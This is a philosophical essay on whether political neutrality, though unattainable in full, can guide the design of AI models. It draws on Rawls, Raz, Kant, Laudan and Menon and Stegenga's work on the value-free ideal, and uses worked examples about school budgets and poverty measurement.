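# Neutrality as a Regulative Ideal: Whether an Unattainable Standard Can Guide AI Models

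## What neutrality means and why no model fully attains it

In debates about AI models, neutrality means not favouring one side of a contested question over another. People have long asked for it from judges, civil servants and public broadcasters, and now ask for it from AI assistants, which answer many people's political questions and can change their opinions. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, cites studies in which AI-written messages influenced people's attitudes to gun control and climate action. Many writers have concluded that no model can be fully neutral. Whether that is a reason to stop trying depends on what neutrality is and what kind of impossibility the arguments establish.

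Suppose a legislator asks an assistant what percentage of the state budget should go to schools, a question that *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) uses to illustrate evasive answers. If the assistant refuses to answer, the legislature will still pass a budget, and refusing helps those who are content with the present figure more than those who needed an argument for changing it. If it reports only that schools now receive 30 per cent, this may be true, but a reader can take it as an endorsement. If it gives both sides, it has to decide which sides there are. Presenting a case for 35 per cent next to a case for 25 makes 30 look like the sensible middle, and it leaves out people who think that parents should pay for schools themselves. If it recommends 33 per cent, it favours those who want schools to receive more than they do now.

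### Procedure, aim and effect

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three meanings of neutrality. He was asking whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' "comprehensive doctrines", their religious and moral views about how to live. A state is neutral in procedure if it decides by a method that anyone can justify without appeal to moral values, or with appeal only to minimal ones such as consistency. It is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to promote one doctrine over another. It is neutral in effect if it does nothing that makes people more likely to adopt one doctrine than another, or if it cancels any such influence.

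Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory of justice. The theory is not neutral in procedure, because it rests on substantive ideas about free and equal citizens. He gave up neutrality of effect because he thought no state could achieve it. All basic institutions, even just ones, make some ways of life easier to lead and pass on than others. A religion that can survive only by controlling the government and suppressing its rivals will die out under freedom of conscience, though nobody set out to destroy it. A sect that keeps its children away from the modern world will lose some of them once they learn at school that leaving the faith is not a crime. Rawls regretted some of these losses but did not think them unjust.

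Much the same happens when a model talks with a large public. If its developer has trained it to lay out the arguments and leave the choice to the reader, it will present a church's teaching that scripture settles the question of assisted dying as one option among several. Some readers who belong to that church will come to see the teaching that way too. To undo this effect, the developer would have to predict how each answer shifts each reader's views and adjust the answer to offset the shift, which is closer to managing opinion than to being neutral.

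Neutrality of aim is too easy to attain. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, imagines legislators who establish the majority religion only because they expect this to strengthen the authority of the state. Their aim is neutral because they take no view on whether the religion is true, yet they have favoured it over others. A developer who tuned an assistant to agree with the larger party to keep subscribers would be neutral in aim in the same way. Patten thinks neutrality of effect is too hard to attain, because nearly every policy violates it, including the protection of basic liberties.

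Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which depends on what the state provides to each group. For example, a council might open a field to any team sport. Softball flourishes because it has many players, while there are too few cricketers to form a team. The council has still treated the two groups alike, because it gave both the same right to use the field. Of all these versions, neutrality of treatment is the closest to the everyday idea of a neutral procedure. It is also the one a developer can check most directly, because comparing two answers is much easier than tracing their effects on readers.

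Rawls and Patten wrote about states, and part of the case for state neutrality depends on coercion. Patten objects to a publicly funded lacrosse ground because taxpayers who dislike lacrosse must pay for it, whereas nobody has to use a particular assistant. Whether a model *ought* to be neutral therefore requires separate arguments. Rawls's reasoning about effects still applies to whether a model *can* be neutral, because it depends on influence, and a private company can have a lot of influence.

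### Neighbouring notions

An assistant can be impartial and even-handed without being neutral, though people confuse these qualities with neutrality. Impartiality is a disposition to judge or help all parties by the same standards. An impartial referee may award six penalties against one team and none against the other. Even-handedness is a relation between answers, in which matching requests from opposing sides get help of equal quality. An assistant that writes one user a good essay for school vouchers and another user an equally good essay against them is even-handed, though each essay is one-sided. Patten counts even-handedness as one way a state can treat people neutrally, as when a council builds a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others.

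Balance concerns how much space and weight a single text gives each side. An article that devotes half its length to the claim that vaccines cause autism is balanced, but it misleads readers about the evidence. Accuracy does not guarantee neutrality either. An assistant that answered a question about immigration with only a list of true reports of crimes by immigrants would make no factual error but would still favour one side.

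Neutrality differs from indifference, which means not caring how a dispute turns out. A mediator in a strike may care a great deal that it ends well and still favour neither party, while a merchant who sells to both armies out of indifference may happen to help them equally. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) shaped much of this debate, named the two cases, as Iwasa (2010) recounts in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Neutrality is "principled" when someone acts as they do because it helps or hinders the parties equally, and a "by-product" when they act for another reason and the effect happens to be equal.

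### The impossibility arguments

Fisher and colleagues argue that the moderate view, halfway between the parties, is a political position like the others, with its own supporters and opponents. Iwasa makes a related point with an example in which two citizens want a public good in amounts of −4 and 6. The state can provide 1, which is 5 units away from what each of them wants. Then a third citizen arrives who wants 1. The average is still 1, but providing that amount now gives the newcomer the full amount they want and leaves the other two as far from theirs as before. Iwasa concludes that neutrality is "almost impossible", which is too cautious for this case, because no point on a line is equally far from three different points.

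Iwasa adds that the state could come close to neutrality by providing 1,000. The three distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are proportionally almost equal, but nobody wants 1,000. Some evasive answers come close to neutrality in the same way. An assistant that answers the budget question with the ages at which American children attend school, an example from Fisher and colleagues, disappoints every camp about equally.

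The argument is decisive when an assistant gives a single value, because no percentage is neutral among three camps with three different figures. It is much weaker when the assistant describes the camps without naming a percentage. Choices about which camps to include, in what order and at what length will usually favour someone, but this is a generalisation from experience rather than a proof.

A second line of argument holds that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Iwasa uses an example that Raz borrowed from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children quarrel and each appeals to their father. Whether he stays out or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Fisher and colleagues treat the point as a reason why neutrality through inaction is impossible. Raz instead concluded that the father is neutral and that his neutrality is unfair to the weaker child. On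 that reading, the example casts doubt on the worth of neutrality rather than its possibility.

Raz's other example bears on whether neutrality is possible. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when the two were at war. Suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying that country to be neutral, but on the ordinary understanding, starting to do so in wartime would have broken its neutrality. Whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline used to measure help and harm, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' rational expectations fix the baseline, and that neither country had counted on Uruguay. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can differ with people's starting assumptions.

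Raz's difficulty also applies to assistants. If an assistant refuses to discuss abortion, neither side gains or loses anything compared with a world that has no assistants. But a user who expected an answer, because the assistant discusses everything else, does lose something, and the side with fewer other outlets may lose more. This obstacle is one of principle, because "neutral in effect" has no definite meaning until someone picks a baseline. It is less serious than it sounds, since people who agree on a baseline can then ask whether an answer is neutral relative to it.

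A third objection is that neutrality is a value that competes with others. Fisher and colleagues observe that the concept affirms tolerance and civility. Iwasa, following the legal scholar Michael Perry, argues that nobody can justify neutral politics neutrally, since a theocrat, for example, rejects the conception of politics behind it. This seems right as a claim about ultimate foundations, and better engineering won't change it. Patten replies that neutrality never needed neutral foundations. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, which is a non-neutral reason for a neutral policy. Neutrality in this sense is a "downstream" value, which people adopt within some domain because of other things they care about. A developer may likewise want an assistant to be neutral between tax policies out of respect for users' freedom to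 decide for themselves. Such neutrality applies only within its domain, and it does not extend to people's rejection of the value behind it.

The remaining arguments concern how developers build models and how anyone could check them for neutrality. A model learns from text written by people with their own leanings. Developers then adjust it using feedback from human raters, who choose the answers they prefer and have leanings too. Stanford HAI also points to the many design decisions that staff make during development. Finally, a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it might lean left in half of its answers to a question and right in the other half. It would then be neutral on average without giving a single neutral answer.

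These facts show that neutrality is hard to reach, but not that it is unattainable in principle, because a biased input need not produce a biased output. A manufacturer can build an accurate scale from imperfect parts by testing it against a known weight. Fisher and colleagues say that some consider neutrality *currently* impossible on technical grounds, and they call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research challenge. The challenge is unusual because testing a model as one tests a scale would require an answer known to be neutral, and the parties disagree about which answers are neutral, so the engineering problem also raises the problems of principle.

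A model could be neutral without anyone being able to prove it because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully discern another's intentions. Philosophers of the state have faced the same problem with officials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some of them moved the demand for neutrality from officials' aims to the justifications officials give in public, partly because the aims are not always visible.

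Full neutrality is therefore impossible in principle if it means a single verdict equally distant from many camps, an equal effect on every baseline, or a justification that takes no side on any value. Neutrality of aim is still possible. Neutrality of treatment is too, once someone has decided which sides to compare, but that decision is itself a judgment.

### Whether unattainability discredits the aim

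A regulative ideal, a term that goes back to Kant, is a standard that guides effort and criticism even though nobody expects to meet it fully. People use it to compare their options and to find fault with the one they chose. If neutrality can be at most a standard of this kind, does the fact that no model attains it discredit the aim of making models neutral?

One response is to give up on neutrality. Iwasa calls the search for neutral politics "doomed" and wants political discussion to turn instead to which good a society should seek. For AI, this would mean developers choosing, stating, and defending the values they want their models to promote.

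Another option is to replace the aim with an attainable one. Patten's neutrality of treatment does this for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a narrower substitute, in which the state should be neutral only between ideals of life that reason cannot rank as better or worse. A developer might promise even-handed help with essays, or an honest label on answers that favor one side.

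Fisher and colleagues keep neutrality as the aim and look for techniques that approximate it. They cite Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, although Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate it. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) defend pursuing an ideal even when its parts conflict. They draw an analogy to algorithmic fairness, where a predictor provably cannot meet three common definitions of fairness at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. When other researchers tested 18 real datasets and allowed a small disparity instead of none, they found many models that nearly satisfied the conflicting definitions together. Dai and Xiao offer no comparable theorem for neutrality and rest the parallel on Rawls and Raz, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The fairness case does show that there can be many ways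 to come close to an ideal that is provably unattainable.

A developer who replaces neutrality with a substitute standard, such as even-handed essays, may for a while build the same model as one who tries to approximate neutrality. Once the essays for each side match in quality, the first developer is finished, but the second still has to ask whether both essays accepted a framing of the question that only one side would have chosen.

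## Whether it is rational to aim at what cannot be reached

A developer who tries to make a model neutral, while agreeing that no model can be fully neutral, has a goal they expect never to reach. Some philosophers think it is irrational to hold such a goal. Others reply that scientists and reformers have always had such goals and could not do without them.

### Kant on ideas that guide inquiry

Kant discussed such goals in an appendix to the part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that criticises traditional metaphysics. He distinguished two ways of using an idea that goes beyond all possible experience. People use it constitutively when they take it for the concept of a real object, and so claim knowledge that nobody can have. They use it regulatively when they let it direct their inquiries towards a point where all their explanations would meet. Kant called this point a *focus imaginarius*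 and compared it to an image in a mirror. The object seems to stand behind the glass, but someone who knows that nothing is there can still use the mirror to see what is behind them.

Kant's main example is the unity of nature. Chemists had reduced all salts to two kinds, acids and alkalis, and were trying to show that these were forms of a single material. They had also reduced the "earths", the materials of stones and metals, to three kinds and then to two, and still suspected that there was only one. Nobody had observed such a single material, but chemists used the idea of it to decide what to look for next. Kant paired this search for unity with an opposite rule, to look for further differences within every kind already found. Scientists therefore pursue both ideals, although they cannot fully achieve either.

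Such ideas also help people analyse what they observe. Kant wrote that nobody finds pure earth or pure water, but that chemists need both concepts to work out how much each substance contributes to what they observe. People use the idea of neutral wording in a similar way when they ask how much of an answer's persuasiveness comes from its evidence and how much from loaded wording.

In *The Role of the Unrealisable*, the British philosopher Dorothy Emmet (1994) applies Kant's notion of a regulative ideal to ethics and politics. In the chapter *Regulative Ideals*, she leaves aside whether Kant's ideas refer to anything real and asks how people use them when they reflect on what to do. She warns that idealists who expect to realise such an ideal too easily become cynical when they lose that hope. Companies that advertise their AI assistants as neutral risk causing the same cynicism in their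 users. In Kant's terms, they are making a constitutive claim, and users who catch an assistant favouring one side may decide that neutrality was only ever a slogan.

However, Kant's example supports less than a defender of neutrality needs. Nobody had shown that nature lacks unity, and Kant held that inquirers must presuppose that it has unity, since otherwise reason would set itself an aim that conflicts with the way nature is. But there are good arguments that neutrality, in several senses, is impossible. Anyone who still wants to pursue it in those senses has to defend aiming at goals known to be out of reach, which Kant's appendix does not do.

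### The case against impossible goals

The argument against pursuing unattainable goals is that people can rationally pursue an end only if they believe they can attain it. A developer who accepts the arguments against full neutrality does not believe that any model can attain it, so on this view the developer cannot rationally pursue it.

Kant held a version of the first premise. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argued that everyone has a duty to pursue the "highest good", a world in which people are happy in proportion to their virtue, and that nobody can make this their end without believing it possible. Because the evidence does not settle whether it is possible, Kant thought the duty itself justifies believing that it is. A developer cannot use the same argument, because such faith may be justified when the evidence is inconclusive, but not when the goal has been proved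 impossible. An engineer who knows that nothing travels faster than light has a reason not to start building a faster-than-light spaceship, however useful one would be.

Perhaps a person can rationally pursue a goal without believing that it is possible. The Kant scholar Marcus Willaschek imagines a badly prepared student who takes a test without believing either that passing is possible or that it is impossible. The student seems rational. This example supports pursuing a goal when one is unsure whether it is possible, but it does not help anyone who thinks that full neutrality is impossible.

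Another reply is that people can act as if an ideal were attainable. An author may know that no long book is free of errors and still check every page as if their own could be. Many conscientious people do act this way, but that does not refute the premise, because how someone acts does not establish what they believe or which end they are pursuing.

A more promising answer is that the author's end is a book with as few errors as possible. Kant's defenders resist this move for the highest good. A violinist cannot perform a symphony alone, but she still aims at the whole performance rather than an approximation of it, and plays her part. They think people should pursue the highest good in the same way. This does not work for neutrality where the obstacle is logical, because even a thousand developers working together cannot find a school budget equally far from three different demands. Approximation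 is therefore a developer's natural end, and it meets the first premise because a developer can reasonably believe that a less slanted answer is attainable.

If the real end is a less slanted answer, though, it is unclear why anyone still needs the ideal. The rule "make the next version less one-sided than this one" does not mention perfect neutrality. In *Ethical Idealism* (1987), Nicholas Rescher gave a reason to keep an unattainable ideal, defending the pursuit of what he called "lost causes". McConnell (1989) recounts in *Review of Ethical Idealism, by Nicholas Rescher* that Rescher thought people can sometimes get an attainable result only by aiming at an unattainable one. A police chief who tries to abolish corruption in the force may get rid of 90 per cent of it, but would get rid of less by aiming at 90. In other cases the lost cause serves a separate purpose, as when a commander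 fights a hopeless battle to impress his superiors. Rescher judged an ideal by the benefits of pursuing it, which can be large even if nobody attains it.

McConnell doubts that these people are pursuing the impossible. A commander who knows the battle is hopeless wants to look as though he is trying to win it. Rescher had argued that pursuing a goal with a minute chance of success is no different in practice from pursuing one with no chance, but McConnell thinks the difference is important.

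McConnell seems right about the commander. The police chief is a harder case, because aiming at zero changes what the chief does. The chief has to follow up every known bribe, whereas a target of 90 per cent would let officers hope that their own bribes fell within the remaining tenth. It matters little whether zero is the chief's "real" goal if the chief uses it to give orders and judge results. A developer could similarly use full neutrality to guide reviewers, asking them to report every framing that only one side would accept instead of stopping at a quota. Rescher's examples cannot settle the empirical question of whether this would produce less slanted models than a modest target.

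Rescher also warned against pursuing one ideal at the expense of all the others. A perfectly safe car with a top speed of 1.75 miles an hour would be a bad car, and an assistant that avoided favouring anyone by never saying anything of substance would be similarly flawed.

### What "ought implies can" limits

The moral version of this argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so nobody ought to make a fully neutral model. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the meaning of "ought". Kühler (2013), in *Who Am I to Uphold Unrealizable Normative Claims?*, sets out the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between two senses of the word. In the binding sense, it means that someone is required to do something, and it applies only if that person can do it, so it is false that someone born in 1950 ought to have prevented the Second World War. In the ideal sense, it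 means that some state of the world would be good, without requiring anything of anyone, so "There ought to be no famine" can be true even if nobody is able to end famine. Similarly, an assistant that favoured no side could be better than every existing one even if no company has a duty to build it.

An ideal that requires nothing of anyone still has to connect with what people do. The usual answer is that they should do the best they can in light of it. A tutor with too many papers to comment on each one thoroughly, for example, should comment as fully as time allows. Kühler thinks that anyone who holds that "ought" implies "can" as a matter of meaning cannot give this answer. On the version of that view he considers most defensible, telling people they are required to do what they cannot do is absurd rather than true or false, like calling the present king of France wise. Kühler concludes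 that the principle, understood as a truth about meaning, is mistaken. Rescher rejected it too, arguing that someone who cannot keep a promise through no fault of their own is free of blame but still ought to keep it. McConnell replies that saying morality sometimes requires the impossible also goes against common sense.

A developer can stay out of this dispute by aiming for the least slanted answer it can produce, which is by definition achievable. The reason for this aim may simply be that slanted answers treat some users worse than others, and that reason does not depend on a duty to be perfectly neutral.

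What if a goal is so hopeless that nobody can even come close? Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, imagine a repressive regime that will stone a woman to death for adultery in twelve hours. Nothing anyone does can save her, and yet it seems wrong to give up on saving her. They ask what kind of duty this could be and reject four candidates:

- A duty to try would require people to intend to give themselves a chance that they know they do not have.
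- A duty to approximate the goal fails because no feasible outcome is anything like saving her, and because people can settle for an approximation after giving up on the goal itself.
- A duty to do one's part often lapses when others do not do theirs. There is no point in mixing paint for a house after the painter has abandoned the job.
- A duty to change the circumstances until the goal becomes feasible does not apply, because no change within anyone's power would make it feasible to save her.

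Southwood and Wiens instead propose a duty to devote oneself to the goal. People devote themselves to a goal when they value reaching it and, for that reason, act in ways that would help if conditions were favourable.

Neutrality is seldom as hopeless as the condemned woman's case, and some of the duties that do not apply to her do apply to a developer. An answer can be nearly neutral, just as a driver doing 65 kilometres an hour is nearly within a limit of 60. A developer who gives up on perfect neutrality also does not abandon anyone to their death. The duty to change the circumstances applies to technical obstacles, such as the political leanings that a model picks up from its training text, which better methods might one day remove, but it does not apply to the obstacles of principle. Devotion would be a poor standard for a developer, because it can consist of acts that honour the goal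 and achieve nothing, and a developer's sincerity does not help users who keep getting slanted answers.

### Laudan's three charges

A duty to approximate neutrality is of little use unless developers know what they are approximating and can tell when they are getting closer. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan made similar demands on the goals of science in *Closing The Evaluative Circle*, a chapter of *Science and Values* (1984). Iranzo explains in *Epistemic Values in Science* (1995) that Laudan called a goal utopian if logic or the laws of nature show that it is unreachable, if its supporters cannot say clearly what it is, or if they cannot tell whether they have reached it. Laudan gave infallible knowledge as an example of an unreachable goal. He thought that simplicity and elegance were too vague and that nobody could detect whether a theory was true.

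Laudan thought that a rational person would drop a goal they believed to be unrealisable. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, quotes his remark that holding on to such a goal "makes nonsense of the notion of rational action". The philosopher Harvey Siegel objected that facts can show a goal to be utopian but cannot show that people ought not to pursue it. Freedman defends Laudan by pointing out that scientists do criticise goals in this way, but accepts that this defence makes Laudan's rule a feature of current scientific practice, which may change. Such a rule would not by itself show that pursuing neutrality is irrational, so each charge has to be judged on its own merits.

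Full neutrality is unreachable in several senses. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, argues that Laudan conflates two kinds of goal, describing a utopian goal in one place as one that no action would promote and in another as one that nobody could achieve. Perfect social justice is unachievable, but people can promote it. In a shorter version of the paper, Cíntora puts full objectivity in the same class. He writes that it would be "akin to a tantrum" to give up a valuable goal because one cannot fully achieve it.

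Cíntora argues partly from people's admiration for idealists such as Socrates, but he concedes that this argument is weak on its own. His better argument is that people often cannot say how much of an ideal would be enough. Someone who seeks self-knowledge, for example, has no particular amount at which to stop. Similarly, a developer who accepted a slight lean towards one party would have trouble explaining to the other party why that amount was right.

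In *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, Cíntora (2006) states the condition more exactly. He argues, against both Laudan and the American philosopher Robert Nozick, that pursuing a valuable but impossible goal can be rational if people can approach it without a known limit. He adds that Nozick's own theory can make room for such goals because it counts an act's symbolic value, the value it has through what it stands for. For an assistant, this has the same weakness as devotion, since symbolic value does not make the answers less slanted.

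The condition about limits is more useful, because only some forms of neutrality meet it. Suppose that three camps want schools to receive 25, 30 and 35 per cent of the budget, and that an assistant has to recommend one figure. One measure of its neutrality is the figure's distance from the furthest camp minus its distance from the nearest. A perfectly neutral figure would score 0, but the lowest possible score is 5, which any figure from 27.5 to 32.5 achieves. Here the limit is known, so the developer should aim for 5 rather than 0, and Laudan is right. If the assistant describes the camps without choosing a figure, there is no known limit of this kind. Reviewers may always find another loaded word or a missing point of view, and by Cíntora's condition it is rational to keep looking.

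However, the verdict depends on how closeness to neutrality is measured. If only the ratios between the distances count, the state in Iwasa's public-good example can come arbitrarily close to neutrality by providing more and more of the good, in amounts that nobody wants.

The charge of vagueness is easier to answer. Iranzo points out that philosophers define simplicity in several ways, such as fewer kinds of entity, fewer basic principles or easier mathematics. He proposes assessing each definition as a separate goal instead of rejecting simplicity altogether. Neutrality of aim, of procedure, of effect and of treatment can be separated in the same way. A developer who says which one they mean, and names a baseline if it is neutrality of effect, has a goal clear enough to discuss. The charge still holds against a company that promises neutrality but won't say what it means by it.

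The remaining objection is that nobody could tell whether they had reached the goal. In a passage that Iranzo quotes, Laudan asks only for a way to detect that a goal "has been realized, or is coming closer to realization". A developer therefore has to recognise progress towards neutrality, even if they could not recognise a perfectly neutral answer. Cíntora thinks that people can make progress towards an obscure goal by eliminating what it is not. Scientists cannot certify that a theory is true, but they can find and remove errors, and he hopes that this brings them closer to the truth.

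This method works less well for neutrality. Astronomers with rival theories can often agree that a planet was not where one of them predicted, but political opponents often disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose an assistant calls people living in a country without permission "undocumented immigrants". One side complains, the developer changes the phrase to "illegal immigrants", and the other side complains. Each side thinks its own correction removed a bias and the other's introduced one, and examining the phrases more closely will not show which is nearer to neutral. The method does work when both sides recognise the fault, as when an assistant writes an essay for one party and refuses to write the matching one for the other.

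This charge is more serious for neutrality than Laudan's other two. A developer can keep working towards an unreachable goal and can clarify a vague one. But without a test of progress that people on opposing sides accept, the developer cannot know whether years of work have reduced a model's slant or only moved it to where the company's staff no longer notice it.

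## Why pursuing an ideal can be good even if reaching it would not be

Full neutrality may be undesirable as well as unattainable, because an assistant that avoided every claim that depends on anyone's values could say little about wages, crime or schools. That seems a better reason to give up the ideal than unattainability alone.

Philosophers of science have met the same objection in a long debate about whether science should be free of moral and political values. Most specialists now think it should not be. In *Sisyphean science*, Menon and Stegenga (2023) grant for the sake of argument that value-free science is neither attainable nor desirable, but argue that scientists should pursue it anyway. They distinguish end-state desirability, how good it would be to reach a goal, from pursuit desirability, how good it is to pursue it.

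Some ancient Indian texts describe the highest good as a mind free of all desire, hope, pleasure and pain. Few people find that condition attractive, but someone who strives for it may learn restraint and may enjoy the pleasures they have without always looking for new ones. They benefit from the effort even if they never reach the condition and would not like it if they did.

### Four readings of the value-free ideal

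The ideal applies only to how scientists draw conclusions from evidence. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that values influence which questions scientists study, how they may treat their subjects and what people do with the results. Defenders of the ideal also let scientists rely on "epistemic" values, such as simplicity and agreement with the data, which help them find out what is true. They object when a moral, social or political value settles whether a scientist accepts a conclusion.

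Menon and Stegenga give three reasons for wanting values to influence science less. Values can lead scientists away from the truth, as when the Soviet biologist Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics for a theory he thought fitted Soviet principles better. In a democracy, policy should reflect citizens' values, and experts whose own values influence their findings can steer policy without anyone noticing. The public may also trust science more if it sees science as value-free.

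The value-free ideal is false if we read it in the simplest way, as a claim that science *is* value-free. Menon and Stegenga think this claim is false even of a tidied-up reconstruction of good science, because epistemic values often cannot settle what to conclude from the evidence. Scientists are never certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad they think it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, and many consider it the strongest argument against the ideal.

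Telling scientists to act as if science is value-free, even while admitting all this, would not remove any values at work in their reasoning. Ignoring values protects those of whoever dominates a society, since people are least likely to notice them. The pretence might win public trust, but Menon and Stegenga do not think that trust is worth having if it depends on a false picture of science.

On another reading, science *should be* value-free. This is an "ought" in the ideal sense, so showing that value-free science is impossible does not refute it. But value-free science might be bad, because scientists might have to hedge their conclusions so heavily that nobody could act on them.

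Menon and Stegenga settle on the reading that "scientists should act as if science should be value-free". Scientists who follow it admit that values influence their conclusions and treat each such influence as something to remove. They need not believe that science would be better without any such influence.

### Bifurcation points and how to remove them

To make progress measurable, Menon and Stegenga define a bifurcation point as a step in reasoning where changing the values leads to an incompatible conclusion from the same evidence. Suppose two toxicologists study the same data on a chemical. One worries most about cancer and concludes that the chemical causes it. The other worries most about needless factory closures and concludes that the evidence is too weak to tell. Their conclusions are incompatible even though the second toxicologist hasn't called the chemical safe, because the first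 accepts a claim that the second says nobody can yet accept.

Only values that real people hold can create a bifurcation point, since otherwise every inference would contain infinitely many. The conclusions those values lead to must also conflict, not just differ. If their values lead one economist to use a survey to study wages and another to use it to study rents, their findings will differ, but both can be right. For the same reason, a choice of terms or emphasis creates a bifurcation point only if it changes which claims people accept as true.

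Researchers can remove some bifurcation points by not making certain decisions themselves. In a drug trial, they assign patients to treatments at random and "blind" the people assessing the results by not telling them who received which treatment. Menon and Stegenga call this bias reduction. In bias neutralisation, a field brings in researchers with different values, who notice assumptions that everyone else took for granted.

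Stronger evidence can also end a disagreement without changing anyone's values. Suppose one scientist would accept a claim at 80 per cent certainty and another only at 95. They disagree if the evidence so far supports 90. If a better experiment raises the figure to 97, both accept the claim, and if it lowers the figure to 60, neither does.

The remaining method is deferral, in which scientists report that a claim is 90 per cent certain and let the people who use the result decide whether that is enough. If scientists disagree about that figure, the philosopher Gregor Betz suggests that they give a range, a verbal description if the range is controversial, or a bare list of serious possibilities if the description is controversial too. Each step is easier to agree on but gives the people using the result less to act on. For example, a government cannot work out how high to build a sea wall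 if it knows only that the sea may rise a little or a lot.

### The red rock and the buried treasure

Removing bifurcation points takes time and money. It may also require a randomised trial that would be unethical, or so much hedging that the report becomes useless. Menon and Stegenga imagine researchers who remove as many bifurcation points as the limits on money, ethics and usefulness allow, and so reach the "minimal value state". This state is desirable almost by definition, because those limits rule out any removal that would do more harm than good.

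It makes more sense to aim for value freedom than for the minimal value state, because nobody knows in advance what the minimal value state looks like. Until the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced randomisation into the design of experiments, researchers could hardly conceive of the bias it prevents. More recently, critics pointed out that drug companies' interests affected which trials were published, and medical researchers began to register trials before running them. A description of the minimal value state written before either change would have been wrong.

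Menon and Stegenga compare the researchers to someone searching a featureless desert for buried treasure. The only landmark is a giant red rock, sheer and full of snakes, surrounded by a crevasse that nobody can cross. The searcher does not want to reach the rock and could not anyway. But the treasure lies at the reachable spot closest to it, so the best plan is to walk towards the rock until the searcher can get no closer.

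In the same way, developers who only want a less slanted model would still need the ideal of a neutral one for direction. But the searcher can see the rock from anywhere in the desert and can tell that it is getting closer, whereas value freedom may be harder to see. Elliott points out in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that an ideal can describe a state clearly and still be a poor guideline, for example because working scientists cannot always tell which of their values are epistemic.

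Bifurcation points help here because people can look for them without a theory of values, by asking someone with opposing values whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Both sides can accept this test of progress, at least for claims of fact. It works badly when everyone has the same values, since nobody is there to object. The desert example also leaves out dead ends, where each step brings the searcher closer to the rock but the path stops short of the treasure.

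### Pretence, costs and minimising

Acting as if value freedom were desirable, while doubting that it is, sounds like a pretence. Menon and Stegenga admit the resemblance but say that this pretence is useful, whereas pretending that science is already value-free is pointless and probably harmful. Their own example suggests a better defence, since the searcher can say "I am walking towards the rock because the treasure is on the way" without deceiving anybody. A company could likewise tell its users that it tries to remove every sign of favouritism from its assistant, that it will not succeed, and that it will stop before the answers become useless. It would deceive them only if it advertised the result as neutral.

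A harder problem is that deciding when the drawbacks of removing a bifurcation point are too great depends on values. Menon and Stegenga reply that these values limit the inquiry from outside and are not steps in the inference. Suppose two groups disagree about whether a cautious conclusion or a more informative one would be more useful to a minister. They would disagree in the same way before anyone had looked at the evidence, so their disagreement is not about what the evidence shows.

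Brown finds this unconvincing in *For Values in Science*, a survey of recent defences of the ideal. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a particular case calls for removing values or using them, so scientists must keep consulting their values throughout the inquiry. They also need values to justify removing values, since the reasons for doing so include democracy and public trust. Brown concludes that Menon and Stegenga have proposed a potentially useful way to manage values in science but have not defended value freedom.

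Menon and Stegenga are right that, by their definition, a decision about costs adds no bifurcation point, but it can still determine what people end up believing. If officials end a drug trial early because a disease is spreading, they may never see the results that would have changed their minds. Their values have influenced the conclusion at a stage the definition doesn't count. Whether to call the resulting policy "value-free" is partly a dispute about words. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, thinks Brown may be wrong in principle to allow only one definition of the ideal, but is probably right that talking about managing values would cause less confusion.

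It might also be simpler to tell scientists to minimise the influence of values rather than eliminate it. People can minimise something without knowing the minimum in advance, just as a computer can search for the lowest point of a curve by moving downhill. Menon and Stegenga accept that this describes a single project well, but they argue that the minimum changes over a longer period, because scientists invent methods that remove bifurcation points nobody could remove before. Scientists who aim at elimination have a reason to look for new methods as well as use existing ones.

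This does not quite establish that they need the ideal. "Remove as many bifurcation points as you can, and keep looking for ways to remove more" would also lead them to look for new methods, without mentioning value freedom. Menon and Stegenga concede that one can redescribe any real attempt to eliminate something as minimising it within limits. But aiming for elimination prevents anyone from permanently declaring the remaining bifurcation points acceptable. Rescher's police chief gains the same advantage, and in both cases its size depends on how people respond to targets.

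### An application: did poverty fall?

Menon and Stegenga discuss the measurement of poverty, not AI models, but their example can be extended to an assistant. Suppose a user asks whether poverty fell in a certain country over ten years. For simplicity, imagine the country has five households with the following inflation-adjusted yearly incomes.

| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
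| Household incomes | 10,000; 14,000; 20,000; 30,000; 50,000 | 13,000; 17,000; 30,000; 45,000; 80,000 |
| Households that cannot afford a basket of basic goods costing 12,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Households with less than 60 per cent of the middle household's income | 1 | 2 |

Absolute poverty, the inability to afford a fixed basket of goods, disappeared. Relative poverty, which compares people with others in the same country, doubled, because the middle household's income grew faster than the incomes of the two poorest. People have a reason to choose the absolute measure if they care most about whether everyone can eat and heat their home, and the relative measure if they care most about whether everyone can take part in the life around them.

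If the assistant answers "yes" or "no", its answer contains a bifurcation point, because the same incomes support the opposite answer for someone with different values. It could instead say that poverty fell from one household to none if poverty means being unable to afford the basket, and rose from one to two if it means having less than 60 per cent of the middle income. Both camps can accept this answer without changing their values, so the bifurcation point is gone. The assistant has left the user to decide which kind of poverty matters.

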